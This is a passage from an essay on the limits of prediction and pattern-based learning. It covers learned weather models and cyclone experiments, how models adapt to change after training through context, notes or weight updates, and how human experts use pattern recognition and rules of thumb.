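A safety margin can help when prediction is impossible. In Peters' gamble, no one can foresee the next result, but a player can choose to stake only a quarter of the money each time. A win then multiplies the total by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9. After ten wins and ten losses, £100 becomes about £113, compared with about £35 if the player stakes everything each time. The player needs to know the odds to choose the best stake, but can see that staking everything is dangerous without knowing them.

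Feedback and margins have limits. Nobody can correct a hurricane's course, so towns have to prepare or evacuate days ahead, and a margin wide enough to cover every possible path would require evacuating much of the coast. Better forecasts are valuable for these decisions even if they will never be perfect.

### Learned weather forecasts

*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast's partial emulation of the weather. The comparison is useful because forecasters can check how well partial models work.

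Weather is also a severe test of memorisation. One old forecasting method, nearest-neighbour matching, was to find a past day that resembled today and see what happened next. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this method would need about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's learned weather models train on about 40 years of records.

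Physics-based weather models calculate the motion of the air from equations. A learned model is a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, forecasters feed each prediction back into the model. In 2023 and 2024, learned models such as Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast matched or beat the best physics-based forecasts on many standard measures. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, note that this advantage held for forecasts up to ten days ahead, and that the learned models ran 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones.

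By 2026 the advantage extended to the tracks of tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned models with the European forecasting centre's ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN model gave a higher probability than the ensemble did to the places where the storm went, and GenCast did so for 78%.

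The learned models were less accurate on a storm's strength. FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

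Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that leaving out detail helps networks forecast the chaotic atmosphere so well. In the real atmosphere, the smallest disturbances grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. In the logistic map, by contrast, a thousandfold improvement always adds about ten steps. Physics-based models reproduce the atmosphere's behaviour, known as the butterfly effect, but most learned models don't. Their training data omit small, fast disturbances, so they learn the average effect of these on large weather patterns without the rapid growth of errors.

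Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran four versions of Pangu-Weather that forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With shorter steps, small errors grew more as they do in physics-based models, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version, so its own errors can build up more. To separate these effects, the researchers used an artificial system of 8 slow and 256 fast variables. As long as the networks trained only on the slow variables, errors grew in much the same way even with the shortest steps.

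The learned models therefore seem to exploit a pocket of reducibility. They cannot predict every gust, but they can predict large weather patterns more than a week ahead.

### Removing the strongest storms

Small changes can turn a familiar storm into one that nobody has recorded. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in their weather model. The real Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but the simulated storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the United States in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals (hPa) lower than Sandy's, and lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. Researchers call such possible but unobserved events gray swans.

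Sun and colleagues tested whether a learned model could forecast gray swans by removing strong storms from its training data. They used FourCastNet, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, and weather records from 1979 to 2015. They prepared five training sets:

- The full set contained all the records.
- The no-strong-storms set left out every record in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the scale.
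- The random set was just as small, but it kept the strong storms and left out other records at random.
- Two regional sets left out strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. To allow for errors in the starting conditions, they ran each network 51 times per storm, varying those conditions slightly.

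Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows the difference. Its winds increased by 85 miles an hour in one day. Nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on the full or random sets showed Lee reaching Category 5, though about a day late. The networks that had never trained on a strong tropical storm predicted that Lee would weaken, then slowly recover. None of their forecasts put its pressure below 980 hPa, while the actual pressure was about 960 hPa, according to the shorter account by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues.

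The other storms followed the same pattern. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, these networks predicted that it would strengthen to about that pressure and then barely strengthen further. When the storm was already stronger than that at the start, they predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable. The networks trained on the equally small random set did well, so a shortage of data did not cause the failure.

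All the networks had about equally good standard scores for global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones. A forecaster who relied on those scores would have had no reason to doubt a forecast of a moderate storm when a catastrophic one was coming.

The networks' training data did include very low pressures, because storms outside the tropics can have pressures as low as those of tropical cyclones. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Low pressure is much more closely linked to high winds in the tropics, and what the networks learned from the other storms did not carry over to tropical cyclones.

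What the networks learned about strong cyclones in other oceans carried over to an ocean where their training data had none. Networks trained without strong storms from one of the two oceans still predicted that every test storm there would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. The transfer surprised the researchers, because the inputs contain clues to location and a network could have learned that strong storms occur only in certain places.

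Even the networks trained on the full data had not learned all the physics. In a real cyclone, the wind and the change in pressure around the centre are in balance, but the forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The networks with strong storms in their training data still predicted how such storms would develop, so they did not need the exact law to recognise a familiar pattern.

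This is good evidence for a version of premise 3. The networks could use a learned pattern in a new place, but they could not extend it from moderate storms to much stronger ones. The experiment covered only one kind of extreme event and one older model, which the researchers chose partly because training it takes little computing power. They expect similar results from other learned weather models, but say that this needs testing. The good cyclone forecasts of 2025 do not settle the question, because those models' training data still included strong storms.

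### Limits on every agent

Because weather is chaotic, neither people nor machines can forecast it for a particular day a year ahead. If a process is irreducible, neither can find its outcome without working through nearly all of its steps. MathWorld summarises a similar argument about software that Wolfram made in 2026. A program can pass every test run so far and still fail on a later input, so finite testing cannot guarantee that it will always behave correctly. Nor can past performance guarantee that an AI system or a person will always do so.

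Within these limits, one agent can still do much better than another. It may find more pockets of reducibility, notice its mistakes sooner, keep a more sensible margin for error or compute faster. When there is no shortcut, whoever carries out the steps fastest gets the answer first, which gives computers an advantage over people.

Unpredictability therefore supports premise 2, because no stock of past cases can contain everything that a chaotic or irreducible process will do. It does not show that people cope with such processes in a way that machines cannot. The removed-cyclone experiment showed a weakness in one way of learning, which physics-based forecasting may help remedy. A program that calculates a storm from equations can produce a Category 5 cyclone without past examples of one, and Sun and colleagues suggest using such programs to generate the strong storms missing from a learned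 model's training data.

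## Change after training, and ways of adapting to it

Chollet's other reason for thinking that no stock of patterns covers the world was that the world keeps changing. How much this harms a system depends on what changes and on whether the system can adapt its behaviour to what it meets after training.

### Three kinds of change

The mildest change is a shift in how common each kind of case is. Suppose a bank's chatbot gets 99% of ordinary questions right but only 70% of mortgage questions, which make up 2% of the total. Its overall accuracy is 98.4%. If interest rates jump and mortgage questions rise to 20%, accuracy falls to 93.2%, even though the correct answer to each question is the same as before.

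In other cases the right answer changes while the question stays the same. If a bus company moves its last departure from 23:10 to 22:40, a chatbot trained on the old timetable will give passengers a time half an hour after the last bus has left. The question looks familiar, so nothing warns the system that its stored answer is wrong. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't help, because it covers only new kinds of case. If facts of some type last five years on average and change at a steady rate, about 10% of those a model has learned will be wrong six months after training ends, and 18% after a year.

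Something can also appear that has no entry among the stored patterns, as COVID-19 did at the end of 2019. One event often brings all three kinds of change. The pandemic multiplied questions about working from home, reversed the usual advice on visiting grandparents and introduced a disease that no medical textbook listed.

Researchers often test learning systems on artificial versions of these changes. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) describe one test that scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way for each task, and another that randomly reassigns the labels of photographs. They object that such changes are abrupt and unnatural, while real ones are often gradual and subtle.

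### Settling or tracking

Suppose a quantity rises from zero by 0.1 a day, and someone measures it daily with a little random error. If they estimate it by averaging all the measurements so far, the estimate falls further behind as they collect more data. After 100 days the true value is 10, but the average of the true values from day 1 to day 100 is 5.05, so the estimate lags by about 4.95. After 1,000 days it lags by about 49.95.

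A running average gradually forgets old measurements. Each day it moves 20% of the way from the old estimate m to the new measurement x:

m ← m + 0.2(x − m).

To keep up, the estimate has to rise by 0.1 a day. Each update closes 20% of the gap, so the estimate rises that fast once the gap before each update has grown to 0.5. The update then reduces the gap to 0.4, and the gap after each update stays at 0.4 for as long as the rise continues.

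The price is noise. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average of 100 measurements, which has only 0.01 of the variance of a single measurement. The running average relies mainly on the last few measurements, and its variance is 0.2/(2 − 0.2), or about 0.11 of a single measurement's. Faster tracking reduces the lag and adds more noise:

| Estimate | Lag after 100 days | Share of measurement variance |
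|---|---|---|
| Average of all values | 4.95 | 0.01 |
| Moves 20% of the way each day | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| Moves 50% of the way each day | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Latest value only | 0 | 1 |

Which of the four is best depends on how fast the quantity changes compared with the size of the errors. If it never changes, the average of all values is best. If it rises by a fixed amount each day, a learner that works this out can do better than all four by fitting a straight line to the measurements, which gives no lag and little noise. Tracking is for learners that do not know the law behind the change or have no room to store it.

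### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that learners are usually in that position. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, won the 2024 Turing Award, and Javed was his doctoral student. According to their 2024 big world hypothesis, the agent in many decision problems is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), which summarises an earlier talk by Javed, adds that such an agent cannot represent the best policy even with unlimited data, so it has to approximate.

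An agent's best approximation of the world depends on which part of the world it is in. A hiker whose notebook has room for a map of only one valley has to redraw the map in each new valley, even if the mountains never change. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton called this the ultimate reason why learning has to continue.

Kumar and colleagues define change relative to the learner. An environment is non-stationary for an agent if new observations keep giving it information about the future that it does not have. Their example is rule 110, which, like rule 30, generates a pattern of black and white cells. The rule never changes, but an agent that sees only part of the pattern and has limited memory always has more to learn.

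Limited capacity alone does not make continued learning worthwhile. Suppose a clerk can remember 100 entries from a directory of a million, and callers ask for every entry equally often. Forgetting one entry to learn another gains nothing, so the clerk may as well stop learning. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge such cases but set them aside as unrealistic. The argument for tracking therefore also assumes that recent experience predicts what comes next better than older experience does. This is plausible for an assistant that works for one company, but less so for a model that answers unrelated questions from millions of strangers.

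A bigger agent might also model the world well enough that it no longer needs to learn. The 2025 thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that different neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are, an agent with enough training in simulated worlds could handle the real one without learning anything more. Javed and Sutton reply that the world grows more complex as computing power grows. The world also contains other agents, and two of the largest AI systems could not fully model each other because they are equally complex.

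*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) mathematically compares the growth of a decision-maker's resources with the growth of its world's complexity. If the resources grow faster, its lowest achievable losses shrink towards zero. Otherwise, under an additional assumption, those losses eventually rise, even though the resources are larger than before. Which case applies may differ from task to task. The rules of chess do not become more complex when computers improve, but a stock market may become more complex when every trader has a better model.

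### An agent inside its own world

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tries to derive the limits on the agent instead of imposing them. It treats the agent as a small part of the computation that makes up its environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn black or white depending on their eight neighbours. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so a patch of it could in principle run any AI program. The patch is finite, so the agent is always smaller than its world, however large its program.

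They then define a measure called interactivity. Let K(s) be the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence s. For the sequence of an agent's future inputs and outputs,

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past),

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when it has the past to work from. An agent that repeats one action in an unchanging setting scores close to zero, because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past does not help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience.

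No program can compute K in general, so in practice the researchers compare two predictors of the agent's behaviour, one frozen and one that keeps learning. They measure interactivity as how much this learning reduces the squared prediction errors. They prove that if an agent seeking to maximise this measure stops learning, it does worse than it could have.

That result follows almost directly from the measure, because once the second predictor stops learning, it is the same as the frozen one and the difference between them is zero. The theorem does not show that an agent with some other goal, such as winning at noughts and crosses, has to keep learning. To connect the theorem to such agents, Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures the capacity for continual adaptation, but they call this speculative.

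In one experiment, learning indefinitely was difficult even though nothing outside the agent changed. The agent observed only its own actions and had to keep producing behaviour that was new but learnable. A standard nonlinear deep network ended up producing actions with no predictable structure. A deep network without the nonlinear steps kept learning. Its actions resembled a changing wave, and it improved with more layers.

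### Learning from the context

A chatbot that learned the old bus timetable can answer correctly if the new one is in its context. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect lasts only while the new timetable is in the context.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a partial explanation of how fixed weights allow it. In each block of a transformer, a step called attention first blends information from the context into the representation of the current token. A set of weights W then processes the result. Let a be that result without the context and a′ the result with it. The output with the context, Wa′, is the same as (W + ΔW)a if

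ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Suppose W and a are single numbers. If W is 2 and the context changes a from 3 to 4.5, the output rises from 6 to 9, just as it would if a had stayed at 3 and the weight W had changed from 2 to 3. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text and to more realistic blocks.

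The equation holds for any context, even nonsense, so it shows that a context can have the same effect as a change of weights, but not that the effect is useful. Only experiments can show how well a model learns from its context.

In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, such as the legal system of a fictional country, the manual for a drone delivery service and experimental data. Experts invented the contexts, altered existing material or used obscure sources so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. Without the contexts, one model solved under 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was 11.8% on the hardest group of tasks, which required finding a law in data or reasoning about a simulated environment. Models often failed because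 they ignored information in the context.

The scores understate how much the models picked up. According to Epoch AI's page on the test, *CL-bench*, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and there are about 17 per task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Much stronger models have also come out since GPT-5.1. The weak results on finding laws still matter, because when the world changes, there is often no manual describing the change.

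Contexts also have limits, which *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews. A context has a maximum length, and models use some parts of a long context better than others. Longer contexts also take more computation to process.

### Notes and retrieval

To keep information for longer, a harness can store it outside the model and put the relevant pieces back into the context later. The store may hold documents, facts about a user or advice that a model has written. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), the advice is a short file placed before the model's instructions that helps it with tasks about an unfamiliar document. Hou and colleagues describe Voyager, an agent that writes a separate program for each skill it learns and keeps the programs in a library, so adding a new skill does not damage the others.

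Writing a note takes little effort, and a person can read it and correct it. When the timetable changes, someone can replace the file. But the harness has to find the right note at the right time, and the note has to contain what matters. Hou and colleagues warn that when an agent condenses its records, it can undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

Notes can also be worse than the full record. Snorkel AI publishes results for Continual Learning Bench, which has 301 tasks in six sequences and rewards systems for applying what they learned from earlier tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an average reward of 0.196 with plain in-context learning, but only 0.132 with a notepad. GPT-5.4 earned 0.189 with plain in-context learning, 0.148 with a memory system called Mem0 and 0.104 with a notepad. The notes probably did worse because they left out useful detail.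 They are more useful when the full record no longer fits in the context.

### Training on the task in hand

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it is in use. In one method that Hou and colleagues describe, the model predicts each next token of the text it is reading and adjusts a set of weights as it goes, so that those weights come to hold a compressed version of the text.

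Another method can train a model without known correct answers. The model answers a question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct and reinforces whatever led to it. If 11 out of 16 attempts give the answer 42, training pushes the model towards 42. This helps if the most common answer is usually right, but it entrenches any mistake the model makes most of the time.

Test-time training takes more computation than answering alone, because it also computes changes to the model's weights. Keeping those changes requires storing a separate set of changed weights for each user or task. Contestants have used test-time training on ARC puzzles, each of which comes with a few worked examples to train on.

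### Updating the weights for good

In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Sutton said that in a system that learns continually, new information "just goes into the weights". The main obstacle to this is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what the system learned before.

A model with two weights can show how training on a new case causes an error on an old one. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned w₁ = w₂ = 1, so for the input (1, 1) it correctly outputs 2. It then trains only on a new case, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ has no effect on the new case. The model now outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

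The weights 3 and −1 would fit both cases, so the model has enough capacity for both. It forgot the old case because the new training did not include it. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, would lead the model to the weights that fit both. Freezing w₁ would also protect the old answer, but then the model could never learn the new one.

Replay works well in large models too, if developers still have the old data. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned from new text and still performed almost as well on the old text. The researchers mixed in a little of the original text and raised the learning rate again at the start of the new training. Developers could update a model regularly this way, although it would still become outdated between updates.

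Learning from one user is harder. Javed told Sequoia Capital that Cursor, which makes programming software, updates its autocomplete model using large batches of data from many users. He counts this as continual learning, but an individual user cannot teach that model anything specific.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tried to write 20 invented facts, one after another, into a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, by the end the model answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly.

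Accuracy on an earlier fact depended on how the later facts were taught. In a separate test with ten later facts, it was about 38 percentage points higher when those facts were taught with varied examples than with repetition. How the earlier fact was taught had no clear effect.

Some forgotten facts were still partly stored in the model. When it could no longer answer any question about a fact it had learned by repetition, the log-probability of a sentence stating that fact typically still retained about 69% of its original increase. Most of its wrong answers contained material from a later fact.

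Even with varied examples, the updates also lowered the model's score on 100 unrelated questions from 81.0% to 62.3%. When an invented fact was in the prompt instead, the original model could apply it, or combine it with other knowledge, 83% of the time. For single facts, then, putting them in the prompt was more reliable than updating the weights, and it did no lasting damage. But this was a small model, and most of the facts contradicted what it already knew, so the results may be worse than for ordinary new information.

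Several other results from 2026 are more encouraging. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings, the weights a model uses to score each possible next token. The affected embeddings belonged to tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven set-ups where training was stable, without harming new learning. The models had up to 12 billion weights.

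Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026), in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, had a model generate new inputs from a few old examples and record its own responses. During later training, they scaled down any weight change that conflicted with this earlier behaviour. This preserved more of what the model had learned than replaying the same material did, and within one family of models it recovered a larger share of the lost performance in larger models.

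Models also tend to forget less when they train on their own attempts, as in reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues' explanation is that, among the many ways to do a new task, such training favours those closest to what the model already does. O'Neill and colleagues found some support for this. Their model ended with 13% accuracy on earlier facts when it learned from a teacher's written answers, and 27% to 31% when it learned from its own answers with the teacher's guidance. But direct training on varied examples did better, at 46%.

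A network that trains for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues studied it in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Sutton's explanation is that a network's random starting weights provide a variety of features, which training gradually uses up. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, steadily adds new units with random weights during ordinary training. Further training then tests which of them are useful.

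Kumar and colleagues prove that an agent's prediction error is the sum of two parts. The first comes from useful information that the agent had and lost, and the second from useful information that it met and failed to take in. A completely frozen system forgets nothing, so all its error is of the second kind. Losing information that has no bearing on the future, such as an out-of-date bus timetable, does not add to this error.

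Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, and hope to combine this method with the ideas behind continual backpropagation in the next couple of years. Javed does not think anyone could simply apply these methods to an existing language model, because the system has to learn from the start how to learn.

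### Whether a system with fixed weights can learn

Besides criticizing language models for forgetting, Sutton told Patel that they learn from the wrong kind of data, namely examples of what a person did in some situation. An animal learns by acting and seeing what happens, and its goal determines whether the result was good. A language model in a conversation has no such measure of whether its output was good, and it does not change when the person's reply is unexpected. Sutton concluded that it makes no real predictions about the world, because nothing that happens can surprise it.

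Patel replied that a model working on a mathematics problem may notice that its approach is wrong and start again with another. He also argued that reinforcement learning gives models goals, such as solving Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because a system can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. When Patel asked how people learn so much in a new job, Sutton said the world is too big for anyone to have taught them in advance about their particular clients and colleagues.

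In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel accepted that the lack of continual learning was a real gap, and added that reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each long attempt. But he pointed out that nobody had designed in-context learning. It emerged because training rewarded models for making sense of long sequences. He suggested that if information could flow across much longer periods, models might learn to learn over those periods too.

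The running average shows why fixed weights do not settle this dispute. Its rule, including the 20% figure, never changes, but its estimate m does and can track a quantity indefinitely. A language model's weights can serve as the rule, and its context and notes can serve as m. The agents that Lewandowski and colleagues define also have a fixed rule that updates a changing internal state. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* similarly argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not.

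Javed accepts part of this. He told Sequoia Capital that a system could keep what it learns in its context as well as in its weights, but would still need to update the weights. Sutton's reason is that a model forms its concepts by changing its weights, and should be able to keep doing so. Javed gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to do it by watching their feet, and written notes would be a poor substitute for that much practice.

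Premise 3, that a system fails where its stored patterns do not fit, is true of a frozen system that gets no new information. Such a system will keep sending passengers to the 23:10 bus. But if a system's stored patterns include a procedure for learning, it can cope with change by reapplying that procedure. The premise then applies only where the procedure falls short.

Any fixed procedure suits some changes better than others. A running average that moves 20% of the way toward each day's value lags by 0.4 if the quantity rises by 0.1 a day, but by 4 if it rises by 1 a day, because the 20% stays the same however fast the quantity changes. The CL-bench results suggest a similar weakness in the language models of early 2026, which were better at using written rules than at discovering rules from data.

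## How people cope with complexity and change

Under premise 4, general intelligence means coping, as people do, with situations that no stored pattern fits. But people don't necessarily work out something new each time the world changes. They also recognise old situations in new ones, follow rules of thumb, copy each other and arrange their surroundings to reduce surprises. How much a machine must do to meet this standard depends on how much of human coping these methods explain.

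### Recognising patterns

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested the memory of a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position from a real game for five seconds, then rebuilt it on an empty board. Of about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, the master lost this advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

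Chase and Simon's explanation is that a master sees familiar groups of four or five pieces and remembers each group as one item. Five items are then enough for more than 20 pieces, even if the master has never seen the whole position before. In a further test with nine positions from published games, the master recognised four and placed 83% of their pieces correctly, but did almost as well on the other five, with 79%. Knowing the parts therefore helped with unfamiliar combinations, as it did for the learner that stored objects and actions separately.

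The study had only three players, but it replicated earlier work by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot. In later experiments, strong players kept a slight advantage even on random boards. Mirror images of normal positions were harder to recall, which suggests that experts tie many of their patterns to particular squares. GPT-4 had similar trouble with chess openings when researchers swapped the knights and bishops.

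*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites an estimate that chess masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. De Groot had found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players do, but the moves they consider are better.

Fires change faster than chess positions and have no fixed rules. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents. According to a USDA Forest Service account, the commanders had about 20 years of experience, each fire changed five times on average, and about 80% of the decisions took less than a minute. Klein and colleagues examined 156 decisions. In over 80%, the commander recognised a typical situation and thought of a typical response. The researchers had expected commanders to compare two options, but they found signs of a comparison in fewer than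 12%.

The commanders then imagined carrying out that response in the building in front of them. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the response, and if they could not easily fix it, they moved on to the next most plausible response. They were checking a stored answer against the present case and altering it, which involves more than retrieving it. This resembles the guided search that Chollet proposed, with the commanders using experience to choose where to start.

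The evidence comes from interviews, and people often explain their own decisions badly. A commander may have forgotten an option that came to mind for a second. The researchers also generally had to rely on colleagues' opinions to identify experts, because nobody can rerun a fire with a different commander.

### Rules of thumb

Economists traditionally modelled people as if they knew all their options, could attach a value to every outcome and could calculate the best choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon replied that there was no evidence that people do this in complex situations. He proposed studying how people choose with the information and computing power they have, an approach now called bounded rationality.

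One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house. The seller decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much, instead of estimating every offer that might arrive. Simon later called this satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough.

The same idea makes chess manageable. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences. In each of two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for a line that leads to a clearly won position and then checked the opponent's replies. A player needs experience to tell which positions are clearly won, so stored patterns make this search possible.

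Some rules replace prediction with feedback. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes how a baseball player can catch a ball already high in the air. The player watches the ball and adjusts running speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The player then reaches the place where the ball will land without having to calculate speed, spin or wind.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist, also argues that a simple rule can predict better than a method that uses all the available information, even when that information takes no time or effort to get. His best-known example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. If only one city has a team, the person picks that city and ignores everything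 else. Otherwise, the person goes on to the next clue.

Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard method that calculates a weight for every clue. Across 20 data sets, including one on school dropout rates, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones. A rule that simply counted the clues in favour of each option was also more accurate than regression on new cases.

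### Why ignoring information can help

The explanation lies in a standard formula for the expected squared error of a prediction:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far off a method's predictions are on average, over all the samples of data it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

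Suppose that two investment funds return 7% and 9% a year on average, and that each year's result typically differs from the average by 20 percentage points. An investor who doesn't know these averages can estimate them from ten years of results. The estimates have no bias, but their variance is 20²/10 = 40. Another investor ignores the results and assumes 8% for both funds, which has a bias of one point and no variance. The noise is 20² = 400 for both investors, so the expected squared error in forecasting next year's return is:

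- with estimates: 0 + 40 + 400 = 440
- with the fixed assumption: 1 + 0 + 400 = 401

The estimates would need 400 years of results to become as accurate as the fixed assumption, because only then would their variance fall to 1. But the fixed assumption has to be sensible. If the second investor had assumed 15%, the average squared bias would have been 50 and the estimates would have been more accurate.

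*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested this trade-off on real investments. It compared 14 models for choosing a portfolio against simply splitting the money equally among the assets. Across seven datasets, no model was consistently better than the equal split at earning a high return for the risk taken, or at keeping trading low.

An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives an extreme example of what goes wrong. Two assets have the same average return, 8%, and the same risk, and their returns almost always move together, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. Now suppose that an investor slightly overestimates the first asset's return, at 9%. The ideal shares are then in proportion to

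9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

Dividing each number by their sum, 0.17, gives portfolio weights of 635% and −535%. An error of one percentage point has therefore turned a sensible portfolio into a reckless one, in which the investor borrows and sells an amount of the second asset worth more than five times the whole portfolio to buy more of the first.

For a portfolio of 25 American stock investments, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic optimising model would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better than the equal split. For 50 assets, it would need over 6,000 months. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Collecting more data would only partly solve the problem, because investors may learn little about today's market from data a century old.

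Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. More models than before beat the equal split in particular cases, but none did so systematically. This doesn't make the equal split the best rule for every investor. DeMiguel and colleagues used it as a benchmark and did not recommend it.

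Ignoring old information can also help when the world changes, as it did in tracking a steadily rising quantity. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared forecasts of the share of visits to American doctors that are for flu. Google Flu Trends based its forecasts on dozens of patterns in web searches. Between 2007 and 2015, its average error was 0.38 percentage points, while assuming that each week's figure would equal the previous week's gave an average error of 0.20. Google's system had learned that flu comes in winter, so it missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009.

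Replying in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Castle (2021) argues that the rule of using last week's figure as the forecast won because it adapts, not because it is simple. Last week's figure already reflects whatever has changed, including things nobody has measured. Complex models can adapt too, and Castle notes that one combining a neural network with older methods won a recent forecasting competition. The simple rule fails during rapid growth. If cases double every week, its forecast is always half the true figure.

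Castle's objection is convincing for flu, but it does not explain why the equal split works, since that rule never adjusts to market results. The equal split does well because it requires no estimates that could be wrong. Both rules have to suit their environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton likewise found an artificial environment in which a more elaborate version of take-the-best beat the original.

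A computer can follow rules of this kind at least as well as a person can. If people have an advantage here, it must lie in choosing a suitable rule, which these comparisons did not test.

### Learning from a few examples

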